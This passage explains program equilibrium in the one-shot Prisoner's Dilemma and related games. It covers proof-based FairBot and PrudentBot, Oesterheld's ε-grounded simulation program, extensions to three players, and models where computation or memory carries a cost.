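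FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To prove that FairBot would defect, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot's search fails. This requires the extra axiom that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. According to a 2021 note on their paper, the versions of these results for bounded programs had not yet been proved. Critch's theorem covers FairBot, but Oesterheld reports that PrudentBot raises open problems once its search is limited. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) list ten open problems about such programs and argue that even the outcomes of single games between them remain poorly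 understood.

### Cooperating one time in twenty

Oesterheld found a way for programs to simulate each other without an endless regress, which he describes in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another. But each run has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both players cooperate.

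Let E be the expected number of runs in the chain, counting the first. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind. So

E = 1 + (1 − ε) × E, which gives E = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, a chain averages 20 runs, counting the original and an average of 19 nested simulations. Each player starts a chain, so the two chains average 40 runs in total. A chain can be any length, but only about 1 in 170 exceeds 100 runs, since 0.95^100 is about 0.006.

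This count assumes that every run takes the same amount of computation, which is right if each program calls the other directly. If each level instead interpreted the next, using two steps to simulate each step, the work would double with each level of nesting. The average amount of work would then be infinite for any ε up to one half, even though the chain would still always end. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long running times among the program's faults.

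Can anyone profit by submitting something else? Suppose an opponent defects with probability d. Oesterheld's program usually copies a simulated move, so it defects with probability (1 − ε) × d. With the payoffs above, the opponent expects

3 − (2 − 3ε) × d.

This is never more than 3 if ε is at most 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects has an expected payoff of 1.15.

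Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round and the real move to the last. He uses the same method to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play once.

### What each method needs from the other player

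| | Comparing texts | FairBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does with the other program's code | compares it with its own | searches for a proof about it | runs it |
| What it needs from the other program | identical text | a short enough proof that it cooperates | that it finishes, and can't recognise a simulation |
| Computing time | one pass through the text | exponential in the length of the proofs, if it tries them all | slightly more than the other program takes |

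FairBot can cooperate with a program that counts to a trillion and then cooperates, because a short proof can show that the program will cooperate without running the count. Oesterheld's program would have to wait for the count to finish, but it doesn't need to prove anything about its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, which is easy to run but may be impossible to prove anything useful about.

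Two of Oesterheld's programs can use different values of ε, and one of the values can be zero. This helps when the players have unequal computing budgets. If the player with the smaller budget chooses ε = 0.5 and the other chooses 0.05, the first player's chain averages 2.9 runs and the second player's averages 3.7. The larger ε gives the first player less protection, because a program that always defects now has an expected payoff of 2.5 against that player.

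If the rich player submits a different kind of program that runs too long for the poor player to simulate in full, the poor player needs a default move, which brings back the problem with step limits. A FairBot can handle a slow opponent as long as there is a short proof of what that opponent does.

Oesterheld also showed that his program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PA can prove from his program's code that it cooperates if FairBot does, since it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. PA can also prove from FairBot's code that FairBot cooperates if his program provably cooperates. Together these give the condition in Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects with at least some set probability. It also cooperates with his program if that minimum is no higher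 than 1 − ε, which is 95 per cent when ε is 0.05.

Programs built on such different principles can cooperate, which is reassuring, but the result doesn't account for running time. Oesterheld's program would have to run FairBot's whole proof search 95% of the time.

### Beyond two players and one simulation

The natural extension to three players is for each program to simulate both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts almost two more runs on average. Cooper and colleagues show that the process may never stop if ε is below one half. The chance that it stops is then ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent when ε is 0.05.

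They solve this by having each program decide in advance how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.61, 0.30, 0.02, the count is 2, so the program simulates two earlier rounds. It runs every player's program on the sequence from 0.02 onwards, which gives a count of 0, and on the sequence from 0.30 onwards, which gives a count of 1. A program whose count is 0 moves without simulating anyone, so the depth can never exceed the original count. The program treats the simulated rounds as the history of an imaginary repeated game and responds to that history.

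The average number of imaginary rounds is 19 when ε is 0.05. Three programs move in each round, so there are 57 different simulations on average. A program that stores the result of each simulation can finish in an expected time that grows as a fixed power of 1/ε. If it reran a simulation every time it needed the result, its expected running time would be infinite.

If the players share the same random sequence, these programs all look equally far back and can sustain almost any outcome that a program equilibrium could. The outcome only has to give each player more than its minimax payoff, which is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff.

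Without shared randomness, they can sustain fewer outcomes. Roughly, they can sustain an outcome if no player gains by deviating with any probability q. This assumes that each of the other players reacts as if to a deviation with the same probability q, independently of one another and of whether the deviation really happens. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first one or two defectors take 14 each and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

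Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects three times in four, based on a random number that stays the same throughout each of the other pirates' simulations. Each of them then sees her defect with probability 3/4. She averages 10.66 pieces if they punish her by defecting and 10.75 if they hire lawyers. Both averages are above 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium here, although it is with shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no other programs could make cooperation an equilibrium in this game if they use the other pirates' code only by running it and can't threaten to run forever.

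Sometimes more simulation helps. In one of their two-player games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability g, and player 1's program simulates it and sends the money only if it sees a fair move. Player 2 then expects

(1 − g) × (2 + 4g) = 2 + 2g − 4g²,

which is highest at g = 0.25, so a little greed pays. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and demands a fair move in both, player 2 expects

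(1 − g)² × (2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³,

which is highest at g = 0. Two simulations are enough to make player 2 completely fair. This works without an endless regress because player 2's program simply makes its move and doesn't simulate anyone.

### When computing has a cost

So far, the payoffs have not depended on how many steps a program uses. Suppose instead that two FairBots meet and each loses 0.1 for running its search. Either player could switch to a program that always cooperates, which would still get 3 from FairBot and would avoid the deduction. Two FairBots are therefore no longer in equilibrium, and the same is true for any deduction, however small. The other player's best reply to the program that always cooperates is to defect.

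If players can choose only among FairBot, always cooperating and always defecting, there is an equilibrium in which they randomise. Let a player submit FairBot with probability 1/3, the defector with probability 0.1 and the cooperator otherwise. Against such a player, the three programs earn:

- always cooperating: 0.9 × 3 = 2.7
- always defecting: 0.567 × 4 + 0.433 × 1 = 2.7
- FairBot: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 2.7

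All the choices do equally well, so neither player gains by changing. If the search reduced a player's payoff by only 0.01, players would defect 1 per cent of the time but would still submit FairBot one time in three. Kovařík and colleagues found the same pattern in games where simulating the other player reduces the simulating player's payoff. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, however much the search reduces payoffs.

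Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives a general framework for such games. In its "machine games", players choose Turing machines, and a player's payoff can depend on how much computing the machine does. In ordinary game theory, a player offered a prize for correctly saying whether a number is prime should always work it out, however long the number. In a machine game, the player should not attempt numbers so long that the computation would lower the payoff by more than the prize adds.

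Ordinary games with finitely many moves always have an equilibrium if players may randomise. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for randomising to show that machine games may have none. If your opponent plays each move a third of the time, every reply does equally well, so you avoid the penalty by picking one fixed move. Your opponent then does best by always playing the move that beats it, and you do best by switching in turn. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no penalty and all the relevant probabilities are computable.

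Fortnow and Santhanam instead reduce a machine's payoff the longer it takes to choose its move, according to Chen's *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010). Suppose each step reduces the remaining payoff by a millionth. A program that reaches mutual cooperation after a million steps then gets about 1.10 instead of 3, barely more than the 1 it could get from immediate mutual defection. An exhaustive search for proofs would take so long that almost no payoff would remain. Fortnow and Santhanam also found that whether a certain factoring game has an equilibrium is connected to how hard it is to factor numbers.

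Players may also prefer to use less memory. Chen describes a model of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players choose finite automata and prefer fewer states only when payoffs are equal. One well-known two-state automaton cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If both players use it, neither ever defects, so either could switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates and get the same payoff with fewer states. The other player would then gain by defecting. No pair of automata that cooperate forever is an equilibrium in this model.

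Chen thinks such players simplify too readily. He proposes that a player should drop a state only if the simpler pair of automata is still an equilibrium in terms of payoffs. The two-state strategy survives under that rule, because if one player gave up the ability to punish, the other would have an incentive to defect.
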